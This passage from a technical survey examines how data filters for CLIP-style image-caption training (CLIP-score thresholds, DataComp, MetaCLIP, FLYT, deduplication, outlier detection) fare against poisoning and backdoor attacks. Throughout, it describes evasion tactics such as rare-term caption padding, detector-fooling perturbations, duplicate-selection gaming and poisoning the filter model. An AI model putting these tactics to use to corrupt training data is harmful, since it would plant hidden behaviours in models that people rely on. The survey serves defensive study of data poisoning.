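3. A CLIP model scores the masked image against the original caption, and the filter deletes the half of the corpus with the lowest scores. On DataComp, the researchers used a fixed cut-off of 0.281 instead.

Training then uses the original, unmasked images. T-MARS was designed to improve accuracy. Training on all 128 million pairs in the DataComp pool gave a zero-shot accuracy of 17.6% on ImageNet. Keeping the top 30% by ordinary CLIP score raised this to 27.3%, and T-MARS raised it to 33.0%.

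Masking printed text should stop an attacker from raising a pair's score by printing the false caption on the image, because the score would again depend on the face. The detector has to find the lettering first, though, and an attacker can look for typefaces or distortions that it misses. Masking also doesn't help against a patched image of a banana with a true caption, because that pair's score never depended on printed words.

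### The choice of encoder

A CLIP score depends on both the image-caption pair and the model that scores it. The same pair can get 0.31 from one model and 0.25 from another, so a cut-off chosen for one model can't be assumed to work for another. LAION, for example, used a separate cut-off for its multilingual model. Deleting a fixed fraction of pairs avoids recalibrating the cut-off, but a different model will still rank the pairs differently and delete different ones.

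Models also differ in what raises their scores. Lin and colleagues rendered common words and phrases on blank backgrounds and compared how OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP scored each image against its own text. OpenCLIP responded more strongly to the lettering. A trainer who switches to OpenCLIP would presumably be more likely to keep images with the caption printed on them.

Li and colleagues did not repeat their CLIP-score test with other encoders, but they did repeat their test of TraceGuard, which also depends on pretrained encoders. TraceGuard's recall on one attack was 100% with one CLIP model and 1% with another. A plain threshold might not vary as much, because TraceGuard uses the embeddings quite differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that the recalls in the table above would hold for a different scoring model.

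### Loose and tight thresholds

Raising the threshold t can only increase poison recall and the clean false-positive rate. The recall achievable at a given false-positive rate depends on how much the scores of poisoned and clean pairs overlap.

A filter with a loose threshold deletes only the most blatant mismatches. It may still delete a portrait captioned as a banana, but it might keep a photograph of a lemon with that caption, because lemons and bananas are similar enough in colour, shape and setting. An attacker with many source images to choose from can use the ones that score highest with the false caption.

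A stricter threshold removes more poisoned pairs but also more clean ones. A photograph of a village festival captioned with the festival's local name may score low because the name was rare in the scoring model's training data. A wedding picture captioned "our happiest day" may also score low because the caption doesn't describe the image.

Both errors appear in the 500 pairs that Maini and colleagues sorted by hand, though these results are for masked scores. In 18 of the pairs, the image had nothing to do with the caption. T-MARS deleted half of the sample but kept about 29% of these mismatched pairs, and it removed 76 of the 234 pairs that had a matching picture and no printed text. Eighteen pairs are too few for a reliable rate, and none of them was a known attack. The researchers attributed most of the mismatches to missing images, so some of the pairs had probably changed after LAION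 scored them.

Raising the threshold also stops improving accuracy at some point. On the unfiltered DataComp pool, keeping only the top 30% raised accuracy by almost 10 points. LAION-400M had already been filtered with a CLIP threshold, and Maini and colleagues found that a second cut slightly reduced accuracy. Deleting the lower-scoring half of a 64-million-pair sample lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 25.7% with the same number of training steps. Printed text may be part of the reason, because the highest-scoring pairs include many book covers and advertisements. In a separate experiment, the same researchers found that adding images whose only link to the caption was printed text hurt accuracy about as much as adding mislabelled ones.

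The threshold needed also depends on how clean the corpus already is. Removing the lowest-scoring 5% or so of pairs was enough to catch mismatched poison in CC3M, but CC3M's creators had already cleaned it, so an absurd caption stood out. In LAION's raw data, around 90% of the images fell below the cut-off. The lowest 5% of such a pool would contain only a small part of the ordinary mismatched pairs, and a poisoned pair could easily score above that 5%. A trainer starting from a raw crawl would probably have to delete most of it to reach the recalls that Li and colleagues measured, although nobody seems to have tested this on billions of pairs.

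## Filters tuned for model accuracy

Most people who filter image-caption data choose their filters to get the most accurate model, not to find poison. These filters often delete 70% to 90% of a raw web pool, so a trainer might hope that they also remove most of any poison.

### How DataComp compares filters

Gadre and colleagues built their pool of 12.8 billion pairs for a benchmark called DataComp. Unlike most machine-learning benchmarks, DataComp keeps the model fixed and lets researchers change the data. In its filtering track, every participant selects a subset of the same pool and trains a CLIP model on it with the same code and settings. The benchmark then ranks the filters by their models' zero-shot performance on 38 classification and retrieval tasks, which range from ImageNet to satellite photographs and tissue samples.

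The pool comes in four sizes, from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs. A training run takes 4 hours on one GPU at the smallest size and 81 hours on 512 GPUs at the largest. Filters that produce accurate models at one size tend to do so at the others, so a group with little compute can still learn something about how filtering billions of pairs affects accuracy.

DataComp also fixes the number of training examples, counting repeats, at the size of the original pool. Training on all 12.8 billion pairs uses each pair once. If a filter keeps 3.2 billion, training uses each one four times.

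### From basic rules to the winning combination

The simplest filter keeps pairs with an English caption of more than two words and more than five characters, and an image whose shorter side exceeds 200 pixels and whose longer side is less than three times the shorter. A text-based filter keeps pairs whose English caption contains the name of an ImageNet category. Gadre and colleagues also tried LAION's rules, and keeping only the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, computed with OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 model.

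Their image-based filter selects pictures that resemble those in ImageNet:

1. It drops pairs whose captions are too short or not in English.
2. It computes an embedding of each remaining image and sorts the embeddings into 100,000 clusters.
3. For each ImageNet training image, it finds the nearest cluster.
4. It keeps every pair in the clusters found this way and deletes the rest.

The winning filter keeps only the pairs that pass both the image-based filter and the 30% CLIP-score cut.

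| Filter | Share of pool kept | ImageNet accuracy, 128 million pairs | ImageNet accuracy, 12.8 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.6% | 72.3% |
| Basic rules | 23% | 22.6% | – |
| LAION's rules | 10% | 23.0% | 75.5% |
| Text-based | 24% | 25.5% | – |
| Image-based | 23% | 26.8% | – |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 30% | 27.3% | 76.4% |
| Image-based and CLIP score combined | 11% | 29.7% | 79.2% |

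From the full pool, the combination kept 1.4 billion pairs, which Gadre and colleagues released as DataComp-1B. A model trained on them beat OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size by 3.7 points on ImageNet with the same training compute. ImageNet accuracy may overstate the benefit of a filter that selects ImageNet-like pictures, but the average over all 38 tasks also rose, from 62.1% without filtering to 66.3%. On the smallest pool, however, the combination left only 1.4 million pairs, and filtering by CLIP score alone gave a better model.

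### What the DataComp filters would do to poison

DataComp does not measure attack success when it scores filters. Li and colleagues point out that judging a pair's quality is different from judging its malicious influence on training. They tested the CLIP score, which is one part of the winning filter, on poisoned corpora. The effect of the other parts on poisoned pairs has to be inferred from how their rules work.

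An attacker who knows the basic rules could easily satisfy them. The caption "A ripe banana on a kitchen table" is in English and long enough to pass, and the attacker can choose an image size that passes too.

The image-based filter keeps or deletes all the pairs in a cluster together. In targeted poisoning, the attacker pairs one image with many captions, so all these pairs fall into the same cluster. If the image is a politician's portrait, the pairs survive if at least one ImageNet photograph has that cluster as its nearest. A backdoor built on real banana photographs is much more likely to survive, because ImageNet has a banana category and a small patch in the corner probably won't move a photograph far from the other bananas. The filter is therefore more likely to keep poison made from the kind of picture researchers usually use to test backdoors.

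Combining the two filters can't lower poison recall, because a pair has to pass both to be kept. The CLIP-score filter should remove most poisoned pairs whose captions don't match their images, but the patched banana image with a true caption would probably pass both filters.

Heavy filtering can also raise the poison rate if it discards a larger share of the clean pairs than of the poisoned ones. When poison is rare, a filter that keeps a fraction c of the clean pairs and a fraction r of the poisoned ones multiplies the poison rate by about r/c. DataComp-1B contains about 11% of the original pool, so its filter would have to remove about 89% of the poison to keep the rate from rising. If it removed half, the rate would rise more than fourfold, and if it removed none, about ninefold.

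DataComp fixes the training length, so each surviving poisoned pair comes up about nine times during training instead of once. Nine repeats of one pair probably help an attacker less than nine different pairs would, because the targeted attack depends on varied captions. Even so, a trainer who deletes 89% of the data but misses the poison may well face a stronger attack than one who filters nothing.

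Gadre and colleagues blur faces in the pool for privacy. This could also help against poisoning, because a poisoned portrait would reach the model with the politician's face blurred.

### Data Filtering Networks

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP model specifically to select data for other CLIP models. Apart from the new scoring model, their filter works like any other CLIP-score threshold.

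The most accurate CLIP model is not necessarily the best filter. When Fang and colleagues filtered the same pool with a range of existing models, a filtering model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict the accuracy of the model trained on the data it selected. One model with ImageNet performance 30% below that of OpenAI's models filtered equally well. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) reports a similar result from a DataComp entry, where a stronger model than CLIP ViT-L/14 was not a better filter. According to Fang and colleagues, the most important factor is that the filter's own training data is clean.

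The best filter in Data Filtering Networks is a small CLIP model that starts from OpenAI's weights. It was trained on a private collection of 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then fine-tuned on ImageNet and two sets of captioned photographs. Keeping the top 15% of the DataComp pool left about 1.9 billion pairs. A ViT-L/14 trained on these reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, 2.2 points higher than one trained on DataComp-1B. Training the filter took less than 2% of the compute used to train the final model.

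A filter that better measures whether captions match their images should help against mismatched poison. It gives no obvious protection against poison with plausible captions, and the fine-tuning may even help some of it through. For the fine-tuning, Fang and colleagues turned ImageNet's labels into captions with the templates that OpenAI uses for zero-shot classification. An attacker who captions patched banana photographs "a photo of a banana" would be supplying the kind of pair that the filter was trained to score highly.

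### MetaCLIP's cap on each term

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, tried to reconstruct how OpenAI had selected CLIP's private training data. Their method, MetaCLIP, selects pairs using only their captions. It first keeps pairs whose captions contain at least one of 500,000 terms. These terms are common words and phrases from Wikipedia, titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and entries from WordNet, a dictionary database. About half of the English captions passed, which left a pool of 1.6 billion pairs.

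MetaCLIP then limits the influence of common terms. If n captions contain a term and n is above a cap t of 20,000, the term selects each of its pairs with probability t/n. Terms below the cap select all their pairs. A pair stays if any of its terms selects it, so its chance of staying is

$$P(\text{keep})=1-\prod_{e}\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n_e}\right)\right)$$

where the product runs over the listed terms e in the caption and n<sub>e</sub> is the number of captions containing e. Only about 16,000 terms exceeded the cap, but they accounted for 94.5% of all matches.

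The cap cut the 1.6 billion pairs to 400 million. Xu and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 on each set for the same number of steps, and it reached 65.5% on ImageNet with the smaller set and 61.9% with the full one. A ViT-L/14 trained on a later version, with 2.5 billion pairs from a larger pool, reached 79.2%, the same as with DataComp-1B.

The cap could also remove much of a poison set by chance. Suppose 200,000 captions in the pool contain "banana" and 2 million contain "table" (both numbers are invented). A pair captioned "a banana on a table" then has about a 10% chance of staying because of "banana" and a 1% chance because of "table". The words "a" and "on" add almost nothing to its chances, since each appears in tens of millions of captions. Of 300 poisoned pairs with this caption, about 33 would remain. That might be too few for a backdoor, though Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack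 sometimes worked with three poisoned pairs.

An attacker can avoid the cap by adding one rare term from the list to the caption. A pair captioned "a banana on a table" is certain to stay if the caption also includes the name of a little-known village that is on the list and has fewer than 20,000 matches. Such terms are easy to find, because more than 480,000 of the 500,000 on the list are below the cap. The cap would still remove about nine in ten of the clean banana pairs with ordinary captions, so the poison would make up a larger share of the banana pairs than before filtering.

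Rare concepts get no protection. About 114,000 terms on the list had no matches in the pool. If an attacker published captions containing one of those terms, the filter would keep every pair, and there would be no correct pairs to offset the false ones.

MetaCLIP never compares an image with its caption, so if a portrait and a photo of a banana are both captioned as a banana, it is equally likely to keep either one. But this also means that an attacker has no scoring model to poison, and the trainer can select pairs before downloading any images.

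### Selection learned from downstream results

The filters so far rely on a stand-in for usefulness, such as similarity or the presence of a word. Shechter and Carmon (2025), in *Filter Like You Test*, trained a model to predict usefulness directly. Their method, FLYT, trains two models together:

1. A scoring model gives each pair in a batch a score, and the software converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
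2. A CLIP model, called the reference model, takes one training step on the batch. Pairs with larger weights have more effect on it.
3. The software measures the updated reference model's error on labelled data from a downstream task, such as ImageNet's training images.
4. It traces this error back through the training step and adjusts the scoring model, so that pairs which reduced the error get higher scores next time.

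In symbols, let φ be the scoring model's parameters, w<sub>φ</sub> the weights it gives the pairs, and θ the reference model's parameters. With plain gradient descent, one round is

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{up}}(\theta,w_\phi),\qquad \phi'=\phi-\eta_\phi\,\nabla_\phi L_{\text{down}}(\theta')$$

where L<sub>up</sub> is the weighted training loss on web pairs, L<sub>down</sub> is the loss on the downstream data, and the two η's are step sizes. The second gradient exists because θ′ depends on the weights.

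On its own, FLYT brought ImageNet accuracy on the 128-million-pair pool to 31.6%. Shechter and Carmon raised this to 35.9% by using the same training method to combine 12 existing scores into one. Most DataComp entries keep the top 15% to 20% of pairs and repeat them equally. Shechter and Carmon instead drew pairs at random, favoring those with higher scores, and lowered a pair's score each time they drew it. Some pairs appeared up to 56 times. This raised accuracy further, to 40.1%, about two points above the next-best ImageNet result for this pool in their March 2025 comparison, though it did not lead on the average over all 38 tasks. They worked with the 119 million pairs they could still download. None of these figures is comparable with the 81.4% of Fang and colleagues, who used a hundred times as much data and a larger model.

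FLYT gets its feedback from ordinary accuracy, which poisoning hardly reduced in Carlini and Terzis's models. The downstream error therefore does little to train the scoring model to give pairs low scores for being poisoned. A portrait captioned "banana" might still get a low score because it is a bad example of a banana. But a clear photograph of a banana with an accurate caption and a small patch could be a useful example and get a high score. The sampling rule would then include that pair in training more than once, in the extreme case 56 times.

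Other researchers do test on poisoned data. *KAIROS* estimates the value of training examples by comparing them with a clean reference distribution, so it needs a clean reference set. It reports results on poisoning benchmarks as well as on noisy and mislabelled data.

### Combining the opinions of several models

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) also combine existing scores in *Mixture-of-Scores*, but do not learn from downstream results. They scored CC3M with several families of image-text model. When each model removed the same fraction of pairs, up to half the dataset, the models had almost no removed pairs in common. Their scores were more consistent for very good and very bad matches than for middling ones, and less consistent for rare objects.

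Mixture-of-Scores takes a weighted average of each pair's scores, giving more weight to scores that are close to the others. This should leave blatantly mismatched pairs near the bottom of the ranking. It could also limit the damage from a poisoned scoring model, because a high score that no other model shares gets less weight. But Wu and colleagues make the weights more even when the scores are further apart, so an extreme outlier isn't discounted more heavily than a mild one. The protection would fail if the same poisoned web pages had reached several of the models.

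Adding a different kind of model does not guarantee an independent check either. *Trust the Model* (2025) describes a compact vision-language model that rates image-caption pairs from 1 to 10. On 4,994 pairs from Conceptual 12M, its ratings correlated positively with CLIP similarity. The paper takes this as evidence that the ratings are sound, which is reasonable for judging alignment, but a filter that largely agrees with the CLIP score will probably miss many of the same poisoned pairs.

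### Poisoning the filter itself

A Data Filtering Network is an ordinary CLIP model, so an attacker could poison it just as they could poison the model that scores pairs for a CLIP threshold. The attacker would need two sets of poisoned pairs, one in the filter's training data and one in the pool it filters.

Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, replacing more and more of them with unfiltered web pairs, and described the result as "poisoned". Even a small amount of unfiltered data made the filters much worse at selecting data, although their ImageNet accuracy declined only gradually. But the added pairs were ordinary web noise, and the damage was general. A trainer would notice it when the final model turned out hardly better than one trained without a filter. An attacker would want a filter that works normally except on the attacker's own pairs, and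 the experiment doesn't show how many poisoned pairs that would take.

The practical risk depends on where the filter's training data comes from. Human-verified captions would make mismatched poison hard to plant, but few trainers have 357 million of them. Fang and colleagues also built a filter from public data, using CC3M, Conceptual 12M and 15 million pairs from Shutterstock. This filter slightly outperformed OpenAI's ViT-B/32 as a filter on the two pool sizes they tried. But Carlini and colleagues found expired domains for sale in both CC3M and Conceptual 12M, so a trainer who builds a filter from them should also check the hashes of the filter's training images.

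If a filter is trained on the pool it will screen, an attacker could affect both the filter and the final model by planting poison once. Wu, Zhong and colleagues say in *DOSE* that filtering models are usually trained on the target data, and they object to the extra compute this requires. They instead use pretrained models that have never been trained on that data. This also prevents poison in the pool from corrupting the filter, provided the attacker's pairs were not already in the pretrained models' training data.

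## Removing duplicates

Deduplication compares image-caption pairs and keeps one from each group of repeats, whereas most of the filters described so far score each pair by itself. Developers mainly deduplicate to save compute and to stop models from memorising particular images. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's technical report on an image generator, cites overfitting as the reason for removing duplicates and down-weighting similar images. Deduplication might also hinder attackers, because poisoning usually relies on repeating an image, a patch or a phrase.

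### Identical files

To find identical files, the trainer computes a cryptographic hash of every image, sorts the hashes and keeps one file for each distinct value. This takes little compute even for billions of images, because it doesn't compare them pair by pair. But a resized or recompressed copy has a different hash, so this method doesn't remove it.

The trainer has to find duplicates by comparing the images alone, using the downloaded files in case a domain buyer has replaced some of the originals. LAION's developers removed repeated image addresses, but an attacker can get around this by hosting the same file at several addresses. A rule that deletes a pair only when both the image and the caption match an earlier pair would miss targeted poisoning, because the attacker gives each copy of the image a different caption.

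Carlini and Terzis warn that automatically cleaning such corpora is "not intended to be a security mechanism". They point out that an attacker can defeat exact matching by adding a little random noise to each copy of an image or changing a few words in each caption, and they report that neither change makes the attack less effective.

### Near-identical images

Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes of this kind, because they summarise an image's rough appearance, such as its pattern of light and dark areas.

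Copy-detection models are neural networks trained to give an image and its altered copies similar embeddings, so they tolerate larger changes. Gadre and colleagues used one to find images in the DataComp pool that matched benchmark test images. It recognised copies with different proportions, JPEG compression, overlays, adjusted colours or artistic re-rendering, and flagged about 2.8% of the downloaded pairs. They did not look for images that repeat within the pool.

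*CopyrightShield* (2024), a paper on attacks that make image generators reproduce copyrighted pictures, rates the copy-detection model SSCD above CLIP for measuring image similarity. It adds that researchers also use SSCD to judge how well such attacks hide their poisoned images. An attacker can presumably run SSCD too and discard any image it would match.

Ordinary CLIP embeddings can find near-copies too. In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster and colleagues (2023) compressed these embeddings so the search could run on modest hardware. They found about 700 million duplicate images, roughly a third of LAION-2B.

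### Semantic duplicates

In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) went further and looked for "semantic duplicates", images that look different but contain largely the same information. For example, two shops might show the same product photograph with different margins and colours. Photographs of two different golden retrievers in two different parks are not semantic duplicates, although a loose similarity threshold can include them.

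SemDeDup has four steps:

1. A pretrained CLIP model computes an embedding of each image.
2. A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters of similar images. Abbas and colleagues used 50,000 clusters.
3. Within each cluster, the software computes the cosine similarity of every pair of images. Two images count as duplicates if their similarity is at least 1 − ε, where the trainer chooses ε.
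4. From each group of duplicates, the software keeps the image least similar to the centre of the cluster and deletes the others along with their captions.

The captions play no part in deciding what counts as a duplicate.

Abbas and colleagues tested SemDeDup on LAION-440M, a subset of LAION-2B that other researchers had already filtered for informative captions. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. With ε at 0.07, SemDeDup removed 37% of the images, and a CLIP model trained on the rest was as accurate on ImageNet as one trained on everything. With ε at about 0.12, it removed half the images, and accuracy fell from 68.7% to 68.3% with half as many training steps. Removing 60% lowered accuracy by nearly two percentage points.

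Other groups have since used the method. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes a separate implementation that cut 377 million LAION-400M images to 199 million with negligible loss of accuracy. NVIDIA documents a version for text.

Deduplication also saves more compute than it uses. On LAION-440M it took about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 11,541 for training on the full set, and removing half the images halved the training time. A clean false-positive rate of 37% would be less of a concern for SemDeDup than for a similarity threshold, because most of the clean pairs that SemDeDup deletes add little that the remaining ones don't already provide.

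### Why clustering is necessary

A corpus of n images contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Checking every pair among a billion images would take about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> comparisons, or nearly 16 years at a billion comparisons per second.

If the images fall into k clusters of equal size and the software compares images only within each cluster, the number of comparisons is about

$$k\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^2=\frac{n^2}{2k}$$

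With 50,000 clusters of 20,000 images each, the total falls to about 10<sup>13</sup> comparisons, which the same machine would finish in under three hours. Abbas and colleagues give 1.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> comparisons for the 440 million images of LAION-440M without clustering. Their figure seems high next to these only because they count each pair twice.

Real clusters vary in size. The 307,000 European Union flags alone require about 47 billion comparisons, over a thousand times as many as an average LAION-440M cluster. Sorting the images into clusters also takes computation. Each pass of ordinary k-means compares every image with every cluster centre. For a billion images and 50,000 centres, that is 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> comparisons, more than the later search within clusters. This may be why adding clusters stopped saving time in the experiments, where SemDeDup took 164 GPU-hours with 10,000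 clusters, 101 with 25,000 and 104 with 70,000.

Clustering can also put two copies of a picture in different clusters, in which case the software never compares them. Abbas and colleagues found that the number of clusters made little difference to the final model's accuracy, but accuracy wouldn't show whether a few poisoned copies had remained in the dataset.

### Which attacks deduplication can weaken

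The table below shows what each method should do to five kinds of poison. These are inferences from how the methods work, not measurements.

| What the attacker repeats | Identical-file matching | Copy detection | SemDeDup with a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portrait, the same file each time | Keeps one copy | Keeps one copy | Keeps one copy |
| One portrait, with noise or a new crop each time | Misses it | Probably keeps one copy | Probably keeps one copy |
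| One portrait, altered each time to fool the detector | Misses it | May miss it | May miss it |
| Different photographs of one politician | Misses them | Misses them | Mostly misses them |
| Different photographs with the same small patch | Misses them | Mostly misses them | Mostly misses them |

Targeted poisoning of a single image is the most vulnerable to deduplication, because the attack pairs one image with many captions. If an attacker plants 100 copies of a politician's portrait with 100 captions about bananas, image deduplication can reduce them to one pair, which removes most of the poisoned pairs and the variety of captions the attack relies on. But if the attacker wants the model to misidentify the politician in general, he can use 100 different photographs, so there are no copies to remove.

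A backdoor usually survives for the same reason. Its images have only the patch in common, and a patch covering less than 1% of each image shouldn't make a street photograph look like a copy of a kitchen photograph. Copy detection might help if the attacker took the photographs from the web and the originals are also in the corpus. A detector that tolerates overlays could then match each patched photograph to its original and delete one of the two. The attacker can avoid this by taking new photographs or generating them.

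If a backdoor survives intact while deduplication removes 37% of the clean pairs, the poison rate rises by a factor of about 1.6.

Repeated captions are a weaker sign of poisoning than repeated images. Li and colleagues note that natural captions also repeat common objects and templates. Thousands of clean pairs might have the caption "a dog", each with a different dog, and keeping only one would discard useful data. Some attacks also repeat captions. Carlini and Terzis describe drawing poisoned captions from the 80 templates that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification and reusing them as needed, so 300 poisoned pairs would use each template about four times. But an attacker can easily reword captions. Repeated phrases are more useful in combination with other signals, as in TraceGuard.

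### Attacks aimed at the detector

Carlini and Terzis argue that an attacker will always be able to evade a duplicate-image detector. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misjudge it, and researchers have known this for years without finding a reliable remedy. A copy-detection model or a CLIP encoder that tolerates random noise may still fail against changes designed to fool it.

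Some evidence suggests that such changes are practical. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) altered generated images so that a CLIP-based search model would match them to a picture and question chosen by the attacker. They describe the changes as hard for a human reviewer to notice. Pushing copies of one portrait apart in embedding space is probably no harder.

The attacker still needs the altered copies to affect how the trained model processes the original portrait. Carlini and Terzis claim that evading detection with random noise and small caption changes doesn't weaken the attack, but this may not hold for stronger alterations. If the trained model's encoder is similar to the detector's, copies that the detector can't match to the original may also have less of this effect. Nobody seems to have measured this trade-off.

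### Which copy to keep

Deduplication can also delete the correct captions that would have counteracted the attack. Suppose a politician's official portrait appears 200 times in a corpus with accurate captions, and an attacker adds 100 copies with captions about bananas. Before deduplication, the accurate captions outnumber the false ones by two to one. Afterwards only one pair remains, and if the software picks it at random, it has a one-in-three chance of being poisoned. If it is poisoned, it has less influence than the original 100, but no accurate caption for the portrait remains to offset it.

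An attacker who knows the selection rule may be able to make it more likely that his copy is kept. SemDeDup keeps the copy least similar to the cluster's centre, so he could add a border or adjust the colours to make his copy less similar. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a similar method that removed about 30% of the training video data and kept the highest-resolution copy in each group. If a trainer used that rule for images, the attacker could upload an enlarged version.

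Choosing at random which duplicate to keep gives the attacker less to exploit and does not seem to reduce accuracy. When Abbas and colleagues kept 40% of LAION-440M, random selection and their usual rule both gave an ImageNet accuracy of 66.9%. A trainer could instead keep the copy with the highest CLIP score, which should favour an accurate caption over a false one, but this reintroduces the weaknesses of the scoring model.

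### Measurements on poisoned data

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how many poisoned pairs deduplication removes from an image-caption training corpus, or how much it lowers the attack success rate. Li and colleagues report recall for other filters, but not for deduplication.

Liu and colleagues ran the closest available test, though they attacked a retrieval database instead of a training corpus. A model answered questions about images by looking up related image-text pairs in the database. For each targeted question, they planted five pairs supporting a false answer. One of their databases, InfoSeek, held 481,782 pairs. As a defence, they computed the SHA-256 hash of every image and deleted pairs with repeated images.

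| Attack | Database | Success without deduplication | Success with deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same image in all five pairs | InfoSeek | 98% | 54% |
| Same image in all five pairs | OVEN | 96% | 78% |
| Different image in each pair | InfoSeek | 94% | 94% |
| Different image in each pair | OVEN | 88% | 88% |

Deduplication reduced the five pairs that shared an image to one, but that one pair was enough to produce the false answer more than half the time. When the pairs had different images, deduplication removed none of them.

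These rates don't carry over to training. A single surviving pair would probably do less harm in a training corpus, where it is one among millions, than in a retrieval system, which gives the pair to the model as it answers. The duplicates were also easy to detect because the repeated images were identical files. Adding a little noise to each copy would have given all five different hashes.

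## Outlier detection in embedding space

Outlier detection deletes images whose embeddings have few close neighbours, roughly the opposite of deduplication, which deletes images with many near-copies. It might catch the patched banana photographs that pass a CLIP-score threshold because their captions are accurate. A model that has learned the backdoor may place these photographs far from ordinary ones.

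Huang and colleagues developed a detector for CLIP training data on this basis. It has four steps:

1. Train a CLIP model on the suspect corpus in the usual way.
2. Use it to compute an embedding of every image and caption.
3. Compare each image with a random batch of pairs and score how isolated it is.
4. Delete the pairs with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

If the corpus contains a working attack, the first model will learn it. The method relies on this, because a patch the model hasn't learned won't move a photograph's embedding away from those of similar photographs. The trainer discards the first model afterwards.

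### Why rare poison looks isolated

CLIP training puts images with similar content close together, so a photograph of a dog ends up near other photographs of dogs. But the attacker's patch is a strong signal that always comes with the same target word, so the encoder learns to group patched images by the patch instead of by what else they show. Huang and colleagues found that these images formed a small region well away from the clean data.

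Poisoned images could look well connected if they were compared with one another. The detector mostly avoids this by comparing each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs instead of the whole corpus. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned pairs on average. Even if a batch of 1,024 contains one poisoned pair, the chance that the other 1,023 are all clean is 0.9999<sup>1023</sup>, or about 90%. When they are, the poisoned image's nearest neighbours are clean images some distance away, while an image of a dog in the same batch will probably have images of other animals nearby.

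Huang and colleagues use random batches to save compute, but this probably also helps detection. Suppose an attacker plants 230 copies of one portrait among 2.3 million pairs. In a search of the whole corpus, each copy would have 229 neighbours at distance zero, so it would look like one of the least isolated images. In a random batch, a copy would usually be the only one, so the other copies would not make it look less isolated.

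### k-distance, SLOF and DAO

The simplest measure of isolation is the k-distance, written k-dist(q), which is the distance from a point q to its k-th nearest neighbour.

A fixed limit on k-distance treats all parts of the embedding space alike, but some kinds of clean image are naturally more spread out than others. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) allows for this by comparing a point's k-distance with those of its neighbours:

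$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here NN<sub>k</sub>(q) is the set of q's k nearest neighbours. Suppose k = 2, q has a k-distance of 0.6, and its two neighbours have k-distances of 0.2 and 0.3. Then

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_2(q)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.2}+\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)=\frac{3+2}{2}=2.5$$

A score near 1 means that q is about as isolated as its neighbours. At 2.5, q is much more isolated than they are.

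SLOF compares distances, but the same ratio of distances can mean very different densities. On a flat sheet of evenly scattered points, tripling the radius of a circle takes in nine times as many points. In three dimensions, it takes in 27 times as many. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) corrects for this by raising each ratio to a power:

$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}$$

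LID(o) is the local intrinsic dimensionality around the neighbour o, which describes how fast the number of points grows with distance from o. If F(r) is the probability that a point lies within distance r of o, then

$$\mathrm{LID}(o)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

When F(r) grows in proportion to r<sup>d</sup>, this limit is d. In practice, the software estimates the limit from nearby points. If both neighbours in the example had a dimensionality of 2, the DAO score would be (3² + 2²)/2 = 6.5. The DAO score would equal the SLOF score if both had a dimensionality of 1.

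### How well the scores separate poison from clean data

Huang and colleagues ran ten attacks on their 2.3-million-pair copy of CC3M, once with a ResNet-50 image encoder and once with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They set k to 16. Besides the patch, the triggers included the Nashville photo filter, a slight warping of the image (WaNet), a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into it, a repeating pattern (SIG) and a trigger optimised for contrastive training (BLTO). Two further attacks used three triggers each. The attacker poisoned 0.01% of the corpus for targeted poisoning, 0.07% for the clean-label attack and 0.1% for most of the others. For the patch, the rate was only 0.01% with the ResNet-50 but 0.1% with the transformer.

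Their main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random poisoned pair gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows SLOF's AUC and the false-positive rate (FPR) a trainer would have to accept to remove 95% of the poison.

| Attack | ResNet-50: AUC | ResNet-50: clean FPR | ViT-B/16: AUC | ViT-B/16: clean FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
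| Patch | 99.9% | 0.3% | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Clean-label patch | 97.1% | 11.2% | 71.5% | 79.1% |
| Nashville filter | 99.6% | 0.3% | 97.7% | 12.8% |
| WaNet | 99.9% | 0.3% | 96.6% | 22.1% |
| Blended picture | 99.9% | under 0.1% | 88.4% | 62.7% |
| SIG | 99.7% | under 0.1% | 97.3% | 13.0% |
| BLTO | 99.9% | – | 94.4% | – |
| Three triggers, one target | 99.7% | 0.2% | 96.6% | 21.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 98.7% | 4.4% | 86.2% | 56.1% |
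| Targeted poisoning | 100.0% | 0.1% | 98.5% | 5.7% |

With the ResNet-50, SLOF and DAO both reached an AUC of 99.86% for the patch. However, a filter with a high AUC can still remove a lot of clean data. For the patch on the transformer, where the AUC was 96.4%, catching 95% of the poison meant deleting nearly a quarter of the clean data.

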